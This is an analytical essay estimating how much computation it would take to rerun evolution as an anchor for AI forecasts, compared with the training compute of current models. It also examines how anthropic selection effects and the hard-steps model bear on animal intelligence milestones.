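If all animals are counted, rerunning evolution as far as humans would take only three times as much computation as rerunning it to the first insects. It would take 1.6 times as much as rerunning it to small mammals, and 1 per cent more than rerunning it to the chimpanzee split. Moravec rates humans at least a million times higher than insects, but his ratings measure the computing power needed to run a brain that already exists.

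The start date makes little difference. If neurons appeared 800 million years ago, evolution had done half of its search by the time the first insects appeared, and humans took twice as much search as insects instead of three times as much.

The assumption that the stock of neurons was constant matters much more, at least for the insects. Shulman and Bostrom base their 10<sup>25</sup> neurons mainly on insects, which did not exist for the first third of the period. If the stock was only a tenth of today's until insects appeared, 5 per cent of the search came before them, and reaching humans would take 21 times as much search as reaching insects. If it was a hundredth, reaching humans would take 200 times as much. The estimates for later milestones hardly change. In both cases, evolution had done nearly half the search by the time the first small mammals appeared, so reaching humans would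 take little more than twice as much search as reaching a mouse-like animal.

### Counting one lineage

Most of the animals in these totals were not our ancestors. A useful mutation in a beetle did not help produce the primate brain, so one could argue that only animals in the human line of descent should count.

For illustration, we can assume that the line always had 10 million members, each with a round number of neurons based on the milestones' counts: 10 million before the reptile-grade stage, 50 million from then until small mammals, 100 million until primates, 3 billion until the split with chimpanzees, and 50 billion afterwards. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the whole search takes about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, roughly a billionth of the total for all animals at the same rate. Only 2 per cent of the search's computation came before small mammals, and more than 60 per cent came after the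 split with chimpanzees. Finding a human would therefore take about 50 times as much computation as finding a small mammal.

This probably exaggerates the recent share, because small animals usually have much larger populations than big ones. If the population fell thirtyfold each time the number of neurons per animal rose thirtyfold, the lineage's total number of neurons would stay constant, and the percentages would match those for all animals again. Small animals also breed faster, so natural selection acts on more of their variants per million years.

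A better reason to count the whole animal kingdom is that we know which worm's descendants became human only because it has already happened. Engineers rerunning evolution from the first worms wouldn't know this, so they would have to keep many lineages going. The single-line figure is closer to the computation needed by someone who could recognise the promising lineage at every stage and discard the others. Even that person might have to simulate some of the predators, prey and rivals that made intelligence useful.

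### Why the total may be too high

Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain uses more energy and often takes longer to mature, and that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits much from its ability to learn. Much of natural selection also drove unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. An engineer could select directly for intelligence and set tests that gradually become harder.

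Evolution also makes very little use of the information in failed mutations. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and evolution doesn't exploit the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects. Engineers can avoid this waste when they train a neural network. They calculate how a small change to each of its adjustable numbers would affect its errors, then change all the numbers at once to reduce those errors. An animal's success or failure in breeding gives far less information about what to change.

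An artificial search might also use less computation than evolution did by running smaller and shorter tests. Cotra noted that food and space determine how many animals exist, so natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also has a large effect on which animals survive. An artificial test could measure ability with less noise, and it might not need to last a lifetime.

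Shulman and Bostrom thought all of this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that a rerun of evolution might need savings of as many as 30 to be practical. Cotra's genome anchor gives one possible figure for the savings. It assumes a search similar to evolution's, but with the more efficient training methods of neural networks, and comes to about 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below her evolution anchor. That gap follows from her assumptions about training, though, and nobody has run such a search to check it.

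These savings may also differ between milestones. If long-lived primates faced stronger selection for intelligence than worms did, more of the useful search happened late, and the true gap between a small mammal and a human is larger than 1.6.

### Why the total may be too low

Evolution happened in the physical world, but a computer would have to simulate an environment as well as brains, because neurons need something to respond to. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects several attempts to estimate how much computation the environment would take. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and running a supercomputer simulation of the atmosphere for that long would take about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Both are tiny compared with 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, but neither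 simulation is nearly detailed enough for 10<sup>21</sup> animals to live in.

If we gave the environment as much computing as Cotra estimates for the neurons, the total would only double, and each square metre of the Earth's surface would get 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. That could be enough to simulate fairly detailed physics around a large animal, but divided among the nematodes it is only 10,000 FLOP/s each.

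The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* makes the more basic objection that neurons are the wrong thing to count. DNA is what evolves, and a brain affects evolution only by helping or hurting an animal's chances of reproducing, as its heart and gut do. The post therefore proposes simulating every molecule. It assumes 10<sup>28</sup> atoms per person, 10<sup>10</sup> people, a factor of 10<sup>6</sup> for the rest of nature, and one operation per atom per second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. The product is 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP, although the post gives 10<sup>70</sup>. As Ahuja and Schmidt note, one operation per atom is almost certainly too few, and the factor of 10<sup>6</sup> has no clear basis.

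The objection is right about how selection works, so 10<sup>41</sup> is not a strict upper bound on the computation needed to copy evolution. But an engineer probably wouldn't need to simulate the atoms in a gut. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

The researcher Ege Erdil started from energy, so he didn't have to choose what to simulate. The Earth receives about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules from the sun each year, and erasing one bit of information takes a physical minimum of energy. After large deductions for inefficiency and for energy unrelated to evolution, Erdil arrived at 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP a year, or 10<sup>45</sup> over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of living things and got 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> using the human body and 6 × 10<sup>40</sup>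 using the brain. Both are close to Cotra's figure. However, they are upper limits on how much computing living things could have done, and simulating a natural process can take far more energy than the process itself.

Finally, a rerun of evolution might not get as far as we did. If only one planet in a million gets from worms to human-level intelligence, engineers who copied our history should expect to need about a million attempts. Erdil estimated that correcting for this kind of luck might be unnecessary, or might raise the evolution anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP.

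Even if success is very unlikely, the search need not be proportionally longer to make it likely, because one long run has a better chance than many short runs with the same total length. If success requires six separate events, each very unlikely in the time available, a run 2,000 times as long is about 2,000<sup>6</sup>, or nearly 10<sup>20</sup>, times as likely to include all six.

### The training computation of current models

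All of these totals are far larger than the computation developers use to train AI models. The table's last column shows how long the world's animals would take to perform the same amount of computation at Cotra's rate of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Time for all animals |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | A quarter of a second |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025) | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 seconds |
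| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 15 seconds |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 50 seconds |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10<sup>26</sup> | Under 10 seconds |

The figures for individual models are Epoch AI's estimates, and it marks the one for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. The last row comes from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported. Anthropic clarified that this includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The largest Claude models may have used more.

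The evolution anchor, at 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, is 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knows of. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would take another 20 years or so to reach the anchor. But part of the growth comes from bigger budgets, which cannot keep multiplying for that long. Cotra assumed that spending on a single model would level off at 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. On her assumptions, which also allow for better algorithms, the chance that the evolution anchor is affordable does not reach 50 per cent until about 2090.

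Current training runs are much closer to the computation in a single human life than to that in evolution's search. At Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in its first 32 years, a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that Anthropic gives as a ceiling for most of its 2026 models. Cotra's lifetime anchor is higher than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP partly because she expected human designs to be less efficient than biological ones.

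More computation does not reliably produce a better model, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet was not markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Today's models can write code and solve science problems after being trained with less computation than the world's animals perform in a minute. For those skills, at least, evolution's total was an enormous overestimate of what engineers would need. But engineers, unlike evolution, could build on the work of brains that had already evolved. They used network designs that people had invented and trained their models on text that people had written.

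## Which milestones escape the observation selection effect

Every estimate of how much search evolution needed comes from a planet where the search succeeded. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* points out that producing general intelligence could therefore be much harder than these estimates suggest.

Shulman's example of sonar avoids the observation selection effect. Suppose sonar evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of the planets that have civilisations, and we start out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. We are certain to find sonar on Earth if it is common, but have only a 1 per cent chance if it is rare. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that finding it therefore makes common sonar 100 times as likely as rare sonar. The same calculation for human-level intelligence leaves the two possibilities equally likely.

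### Two rules and a coin toss

This calculation treats Earth as a random draw from the planets that have civilisations. Whether it should depends on which of the two rival rules is correct. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the rules with an imaginary coin toss.

God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each in a separate room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. The rooms are numbered from 1. Nobody can see into the other rooms, but everyone knows the set-up. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

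Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since there would be people in rooms either way. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people are if it landed tails. Finding that you are in one of those ten rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

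Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number you should think tails 100 times as likely. Seeing the number then shifts the odds by 100 to 1 towards heads, which makes them even.

Shulman compares SIA to a radio show that flips a coin and then calls either one or a hundred random numbers from the telephone directory. If your phone rings, the show probably made a hundred calls. Few people would dispute that, because the people who got no call also exist, and you could have been one of them. The disagreement over SIA is about whether being born is like getting a call.

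### What the rules imply about evolution

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence is not evidence of whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Shulman applies SSA to planets instead of people, treating Earth as a random sample from the planets with civilisations. Intelligence evolved on all of those planets, so we learn nothing from the fact that it evolved on Earth, but other facts about Earth can still be informative.

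Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us as there would be in the hard case, where it evolves on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard case is false.

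SIA does not favour the easiest evolution, though. It counts only observers whose situation matches ours, and we live on a planet that took about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, most civilisations would appear much earlier in their planets' histories, and some might have colonised the Earth before we evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system.

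Both rules have awkward consequences. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a small probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Under SSA, the answer can depend on which reference class you choose. In the coin toss, if your class includes only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, your room number doesn't change the odds. SIA avoids this problem because a larger class makes you more likely to exist but less likely to be the particular member you are, and the two effects cancel.

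The evolutionary record barely affects the conclusion of someone who accepts SIA. It matters mainly to people who reason by SSA, and the rest of the argument about milestones assumes SSA unless SIA is mentioned.

### Ancestors and separate lineages

The selection effect comes from the need for observers, but it can also affect milestones reached before humans, because many of them were necessary for us to exist. Our ancestors included reptile-grade animals and, later, small mammals with rodent-grade brains. If our route to intelligence had to pass through these stages, every civilisation that took the same route will find them in its past, even if they almost never occur on other planets.

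Animals outside our line of descent are better evidence. We could have evolved without octopuses or crows, so if their abilities were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find them here. The physicist Don Page (2007) made the general argument in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*. He wrote that we can argue that a step is probable on a random planet only if it lies off our ancestral line, and then only for planets where the earlier steps have already happened. Steps on our line might be so improbable that they have occurred nowhere else among the 10<sup>24</sup> or so planets in the observable universe. Page thought it would be interesting to see which features of intelligence octopuses had developed since their split from us, and which only our line had developed.

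His condition about earlier steps limits what we can learn from any separate lineage. Octopuses are evidence about how easily complex brains evolve from worms that already have neurons, but not about how easily such worms evolve.

Few writers, if any, seem to have proposed calibrating AI forecasts on pre-human animals on the grounds that those animals escape the selection effect. Page does not discuss AI. Shulman and Bostrom do, but they use separate lineages to judge whether human intelligence was hard to evolve, and they don't recommend measuring machines against insects or octopuses. Moravec put great weight on the intelligence of distantly related animals in 1976, but Shulman and Bostrom count him among those who overlooked the selection effect.

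Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. For example, sabre-toothed predators evolved among both marsupials and placental mammals. The table sorts the milestones by whether a separate lineage reached a similar level. The entries in the last column hold under SSA, given that the earlier steps occurred.

| Milestone | On our line of descent? | Separate lineages at this level | Evidence that it is easy to reach |
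|---|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | Yes | Possibly comb jellies | Weak |
| Insect-grade brains | Probably, in early vertebrates | Insects, octopuses | Fairly strong |
| Reptile-grade brains | Yes | Octopuses | Fairly strong, but from one lineage |
| Rodent-grade brains | Yes | Birds, arguably octopuses | Fairly strong |
| Monkey-grade brains | Yes | Arguably crows and elephants | Moderate |
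| Human-level intelligence | Yes | None | None |

Living mice and monkeys are not our ancestors, but they do not count as separate cases, because they inherited their basic brain design from the same early mammals as we did. Insects are separate, but a slightly less clean case than octopuses. Early mammals probably ate a lot of insects, and if our ancestors needed them as food, some of the selection effect applies to insects too.

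### A worked example with rodent-grade brains

Suppose rodent-level brains arise on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of the planets where nervous systems evolve, and we start out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. To update on a piece of evidence, we multiply our starting odds that such brains are common by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if they are common divided by its probability if they are rare.

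Under either hypothesis, we were certain to find small mammals among our ancestors, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay even.

Now suppose a separate lineage also reached this level, independently of ours. We would be certain to see this if rodent-grade brains are common, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of seeing it if they are rare. Seeing it is therefore 100 times as likely if they are common, which raises the probability that they are common from 50 to 99 per cent.

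Real lineages are not fully independent, because they have a common ancestor and live on the same planet. Let *s* be the probability that, if rodent-grade brains are rare, the rare ingredient was something that both lineages shared. In that case the second lineage was bound to succeed once ours had. Otherwise, it had a 1 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01)

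| Probability of shared luck (*s*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that rodent-grade brains are common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99% |
| 1% | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 2 | 66% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Even a 10 per cent chance of shared luck (*s*) removes most of the evidence. Adding more lineages hardly helps if they all share the same ancestor. At this value of *s*, a second separate lineage raises the ratio only from 9.2 to 10, and further lineages cannot raise it above 10. One very distant relative can therefore provide more evidence than a dozen clever species that are closer to us.

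The starting odds also matter. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 that rodent-grade brains are rare would still favour that view by 10 to 1 after seeing a fully independent case. Shulman makes the same general point about evolutionary evidence under SSA, which should change our minds but not by extreme ratios.

If the later steps to civilisation are equally likely on both hypotheses, common rodent-grade brains would lead to 100 times as many civilisations as rare ones. Under SIA, every ratio in the table is then 100 times larger. Even our own ancestors would give a ratio of 100, so it matters much less whether our ancestors or a separate lineage reached the milestone.

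### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Octopuses are the most distant of the three relatives. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the worm from which octopuses and humans both descend had an extremely primitive nervous system, and was also an ancestor of earthworms and nematodes. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they can remember, communicate by visual signals and use tools. The newer molecular-clock dates are consistent with a split at least 560 million years ago. The split may be older still, but the argument depends on how simple the common ancestor was, and an earlier date would not make that ancestor more complex.

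The crow family split from our line later, when the common ancestor already had a reptile-grade brain. Shulman and Bostrom date the split to about 300 million years ago, but fossils and footprints of early reptile-grade animals now suggest at least 320 million, and possibly 355 million. Crows make tools from sticks and leaves, pass on ways of using them, and deceive each other to protect their food stores. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later found that wild-caught crows of her species also bend twigs when making tools, so Betty may have been applying an existing habit to a new material.

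Neuron counts may be better evidence than these feats for the rodent-grade milestone. Kverková and her colleagues found jumps in neuron numbers in the first birds and the first mammals, and both jumps started from reptile-grade brains. Evolution therefore went from a reptile's number of neurons to a small mammal's, or beyond, at least twice.

Elephants split from our line about 100 million years ago. By then small mammals had already existed for more than 100 million years, so both lineages inherited a rodent-level brain. Elephants are therefore not evidence of how hard that milestone was to reach, but they are evidence about the later steps. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that found elephants comparable to non-human great apes in tool use, number sense, empathy and the ability to recognise themselves in a mirror.

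Each of these animals makes it less plausible that one particular ability, such as complex learning, memory or tool use, was the great barrier to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this should also lower our overall confidence that intelligence is hard, since that confidence is the sum of our confidence in all the particular ways it could be hard.

Human-level intelligence has not evolved independently in any other lineage, and biologists have long disagreed about how likely it was. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) contrasts the views of Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris. Gould thought chance played a large part in evolution, and pointed to the many body plans that appeared in the Cambrian period and how arbitrarily some of them seemed to die out. Conway Morris thought evolution was so convergent that human-like intelligence was probable. *Paleontological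 Tests* (2007) argues instead that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution.

For Shulman, the separate lineages leave three main possibilities:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor.
- The step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to that of a human is very hard.
- The common ancestor happened to have an unusual brain design that was easy to extend.

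The main objections to the evidence from animals are that the second or third possibility might be true.

### Luck in the common ancestor

All of these lineages inherited neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that nervous systems had evolved only once on Earth. If so, neurons could have been almost impossibly hard to evolve, and comparing octopuses with humans would not reveal it. The possibility that comb jellies evolved their nerve cells independently weakens this objection a little. But comb jellies share an ancestor with us, and their neurons and ours may have evolved from the same inherited parts.

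Lucky events that are harder to spot could matter as much. Eyes evolved in many lineages and differ greatly between humans, octopuses and flies, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had. That ancestor might also have had some obscure mechanism that was as important for intelligence as these were for eyes, and extraordinarily unlikely to arise.

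Nervous systems might also evolve easily, but mostly in designs that can never develop into a human-level brain. The first nervous system on a planet might fill all the available niches and prevent better designs from getting started. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, while the few that did would have histories much like ours.

How much this matters for AI depends on what the luck produced. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* reports that Nick Lane considers the cell merger behind complex life extremely unlikely. Engineers don't have to repeat it, because they already have computers. Neurons are a more serious concern, because a good brain design is part of what AI developers are looking for. But Shulman points out that researchers can study and dissect animal nervous systems. Engineers can therefore copy the design even if evolution found it by luck.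 Shulman and Bostrom add that computer models of single neurons have been impressively accurate, though they might still miss something important.

### Brains that do not scale up

Octopuses and crows may behave intelligently without having the kind of brain that could evolve into a human one. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people but use methods that do not easily transfer to other tasks.

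*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how such a gap might arise. In its model, intelligence has an easy part, which ordinary natural selection can improve step by step, and a hard part, which contains most of the complexity and appears only through extraordinary luck. Until the hard part appears, a crude substitute does its job in a narrow range of situations. Once it appears, it connects to the easy part that evolution has already refined. Humans would then have a great deal in common with other animals, even though the animals lacked the hard part.

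Evidence from octopuses and crows can't rule this model out, because these animals might have only the easy part. Their abilities appear fairly general, which makes the comparison with chess programs less convincing, but nobody knows how far their brains could scale.

The objection affects the two uses of milestones differently. Whether bird brains could ever evolve to human level doesn't matter for judging whether a rodent-grade brain is easy to reach, but it matters a lot for judging how far a rodent-grade machine is from human level. The machine might have the easy part and lack the hard one, in which case we could infer little about the remaining work from how easy the machine was to build.

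### Why there are no rival civilisations

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following, so we might not find several such species even if that intelligence evolves easily from the level of a crow or an elephant. Humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool-user, and Shulman and Bostrom blame us for the loss of every other human-like species. If this is typical, most civilisations will be alone on their planets. The pattern would be different if most intelligent species were unable to build technology, as whales and dolphins may be, but most of the clever animals in these comparisons can handle tools.

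This reply explains the absence of rivals, but it is no evidence that the last step was easy, because we would expect to be alone whether it was easy or hard.

Shulman and Bostrom also think that estimates of how often human-level intelligence evolves need a statistical correction. Some researchers apply the same kind of correction to disasters. If humans could evolve only after 10 million years without an asteroid impact, we will find such a period in our past however frequent impacts are, so our history may make impacts look rarer than they are. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this effect is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. If he is right, the analogy with disasters gives less support to a correction here. The reply about rivals holds whichever statistical method is right, because a species that quickly takes over its planet will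 be alone in any case.

### Brain size before the dinosaurs died out

Another objection comes from fossils. Some charts of brain size, adjusted for body size, show almost no increase during the Mesozoic era, from about 252 to 66 million years ago. The increase begins after the asteroid impact that killed off the large dinosaurs. Perhaps dinosaurs and other animals of the time had kept more intelligent species from emerging. Crows, elephants and humans would then all owe their intelligence to the same accident. The impact also had to be large enough to break up the old ecosystems but small enough for the ancestors of all three to survive.

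In the worked example, such an accident counts as shared luck, so it would reduce the likelihood ratio for crows and elephants. But the charts are weak evidence. *Paleontological Tests* criticises one that gives humans and dolphins a line each but draws a single line for thousands of species of archaic mammals. If the chart showed every species separately, some lines would rise, some would fall and the vast majority would stay level. This criticism weakens both the case that the impact set off a general rise in intelligence and the case for convergence. The paper also denies that different animal groups' having brains that are large for their body size are independent cases.

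The apparent fine-tuning of the impact is not good evidence of rarity either. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that observers cannot use their own planet's history to judge how important catastrophes generally are for evolution. If observers can evolve only after an impact of the right size, they will all find one in their planet's past. For the same reason, we can't dismiss the impact as unimportant just because observers evolved on Earth.

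The objection hardly affects the rodent-grade milestone, because small mammals appeared some 150 million years before the impact. The first birds, which saw one of the major jumps in neuron numbers, also lived long before it. Octopuses are harder to assess because their soft bodies rarely fossilise, so nobody can chart their brain size over time. They evolved in the sea, where dinosaurs were not the animals holding them back, though the extinction changed life there too.

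Even if crows and elephants did need a meteor impact to evolve, that would matter more for estimating how common intelligence is on other planets than for building it. Shulman and Bostrom think geology and meteor impacts are unlikely to correspond to serious problems for AI designers, who can choose the conditions in which their systems develop.

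## What the dates of the milestones can and cannot show

No separate lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so we cannot learn how hard it was to get there from an animal like a monkey by comparing lineages. The dates of the milestones also provide evidence, because although every civilisation will find the necessary milestones in its past, they could have come early or late in its planet's history. Shulman considers a case in which intelligence appeared in the first 1 per cent of the period in which Earth can support life. That would be very likely if intelligence evolved easily and very unlikely if it was hard. Intelligence actually took about four-fifths of the period to appear, so he concludes that it is not very easy to evolve.

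We can study these milestones only because our ancestors reached them before Earth became uninhabitable. This deadline distorts the dates we observe, which makes it harder to infer how difficult the milestones were to reach.

### Carter's argument

The physicist Brandon Carter noted a coincidence in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a civilisation on Earth, and the Sun can burn steadily for about 10 billion. Nothing obvious connects the two figures, since one depends on mutation and selection and the other on the physics of stars, so they could easily have differed by a factor of a million.

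Carter compared the time that evolution typically needs to produce a civilisation with the time available:

- If it typically needs much less, most civilisations appear early, and it is hard to explain why ours took so long.
- If it needs about the same, two unrelated processes happen to match. Carter set this aside as implausible without further evidence.
- If it needs much more, most planets run out of time. The few that succeed are lucky, and most of them succeed fairly late, because finishing very early would take even more luck.

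Only the last possibility makes our late arrival unsurprising, so Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are extremely rare. His reasoning relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption.

Carter supposed that evolution is slow because it must pass a few critical steps, which later writers call hard steps. A hard step is a transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period.

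### Five locks in one hour

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) showed how a deadline hides the difficulty of such steps. Suppose you have one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The first lock has one dial with ten numbers, and each later lock has one more such dial, so each lock normally takes ten times as long as the one before. The last column gives the average times in the rare attempts that open all five.

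| Lock | Expected time without a deadline (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In the successful attempts, the five-dial lock takes no longer on average than the four-dial lock. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the attempts that succeed.

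This happens because a lock that normally takes 10 hours is about equally likely to open in any minute of the hour, and so is one that normally takes 100 hours. The 100-hour lock opens within the hour less often, but when it does, it opens at about the same time on average. The two easiest locks almost always open within the hour, so the deadline hardly changes their averages.

The time an evolutionary transition took on Earth is a reasonable guide to its difficulty if it normally takes about 10 million years. But if it normally takes far longer than the Earth will be habitable, we can learn almost nothing from that time about whether the expected wait was 100 billion years or a trillion trillion.

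### The chance of finishing this early

The mathematics is short if each hard step has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous step has happened:

1. If a step has a small chance *r* of happening in any one year, its chance of happening within *t* years is about *r* × *t*.
2. The chance that *n* hard steps have all happened in order by time *t* is about *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> × … × *r*<sub>n</sub> × *t*<sup>n</sup> ÷ *n*!. The division by *n*! is there because only one of the *n*! possible orders is the right one.
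3. Let *T* be the whole habitable period. Of the planets that succeed by time *T*, the share that have already succeeded by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)<sup>n</sup>.

The rates *r* cancel out in the last line, so we can learn little from the dates about how hard each step was. We can still learn something about how many hard steps there were, because *n* remains. On successful planets, *n* hard steps divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, counting the time left at the end as one gap.

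Carter thought that Earth was about halfway through its habitable period. If so, the chance that all the hard steps would be finished by now is one in two with one step, one in four with two and one in eight with three. He concluded that there had been one or two hard steps.

In later climate models, the brightening Sun ends complex life on Earth much sooner. Shulman and Bostrom use a figure of 1.1 billion years from now, which makes the habitable period about 5.5 billion years long. 80 per cent of that period has passed, so the chance of finishing this early is 0.8<sup>n</sup>.

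| Number of hard steps | Successful planets that finish this early | Average time left over (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.05 |

Published estimates of the number of steps mostly fall between four and seven. Carter raised his own estimate to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), and a simulation by Hanson gave four to seven, according to the LessWrong page *great filter*. Another researcher found that even 12 steps were compatible with the evidence.

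These numbers depend on how long the Earth will remain habitable. Carter acknowledged in 1983 that an unforeseen change in climate might soon make it uninhabitable. If only 100 million years were left, even a planet with 100 hard steps would have an 11 per cent chance of completing them as early as we did.

Carter had expected far more hard steps. The fossil record seems to show a major advance, such as the placenta, every 100 million years or so, which suggested dozens of them. He thought the best explanation for the discrepancy was that many of these advances were improbable but unnecessary. Civilisation might have arisen among egg-laying animals, for example. If he was right, some of the animal milestones on our line of descent might not be necessary for intelligence.

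### Hard steps since each milestone

Suppose there were seven hard steps, and the last was human intelligence, which has only just evolved. Each of the other six would have been equally likely to fall at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years. The 600 million years since the first nervous systems are 14 per cent of that time, so we should expect about 0.8 (6 × 0.14) of those six steps to fall within them. The table repeats the calculation for other milestones and other numbers of hard steps.

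| Period up to now | Other hard steps expected, if 4 in total | If 7 in total | If 12 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the first nervous systems (600 million years) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Since early reptile-grade animals (355 million) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Since small mammals (220 million) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Since early primates (60 million) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Since the chimpanzee split (6 million) | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.015 |

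If there were seven hard steps, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the other six came after the first small mammals, and less than a 1 per cent chance that one came after the split with chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom likewise infer that at most one hard step has occurred since that split.

For AI, this limits how much luck could have been involved between the later milestones. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the selection effect cannot account for hundreds or thousands of lucky steps. If getting from a small mammal to a human had taken dozens of hard steps, a planet that succeeded would almost certainly have done so much closer to its deadline. Ordinary natural selection, working at roughly its normal speed, therefore probably produced most of the progress from small mammals to apes.

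But the model allows one hard step at the very end and puts no limit on its difficulty. One such step is enough to leave a monkey-level machine very far from human level. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how language could have been such a step. If language needed a particular combination of genetic variants that were useless separately, natural selection could not have built it up gradually, and the combination might have arisen only by extraordinary luck. Other researchers think language evolved gradually, as the eye did. Even if it was a lucky accident, AI developers who train on human text do not need that accident to happen again.

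The dates give some reason to doubt that the final step was hard. Shulman dates the great ape family to between 14 and 18 million years ago. If only an animal with an ape's brain could take the final step, evolution completed it in 18 million years at most. With seven hard steps, the average wait for each would have been about 600 million years, and only 2 or 3 per cent of planets that complete all seven would have such a short wait for the last one. *Computation complexity of AGI design* raises the same problem and answers it with the model in which intelligence has an easy part and a hard part. If the hard part did not need an ape's brain, the wait for it could have begun long before there were apes, which would make the short interval much less surprising.

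The model also allows for a hard step early in the history of animals. With seven steps in total, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one of the other six came after the first nervous systems. Shulman suggests that it could have been a change in neural architecture that nobody would notice in a fossil but later allowed brains to grow.

Finally, steps that are easy in this sense can still take a huge amount of computation. A transition that normally takes 100 million years counts as easy because it fits comfortably within the habitable period. At the rate behind Cotra's evolution anchor, the world's animals perform about 3 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP in 100 million years. If there were no hard steps, we could expect evolution to succeed with the resources of one planet, but those are still far greater than any AI developer's.

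### Estimating how hard the steps were

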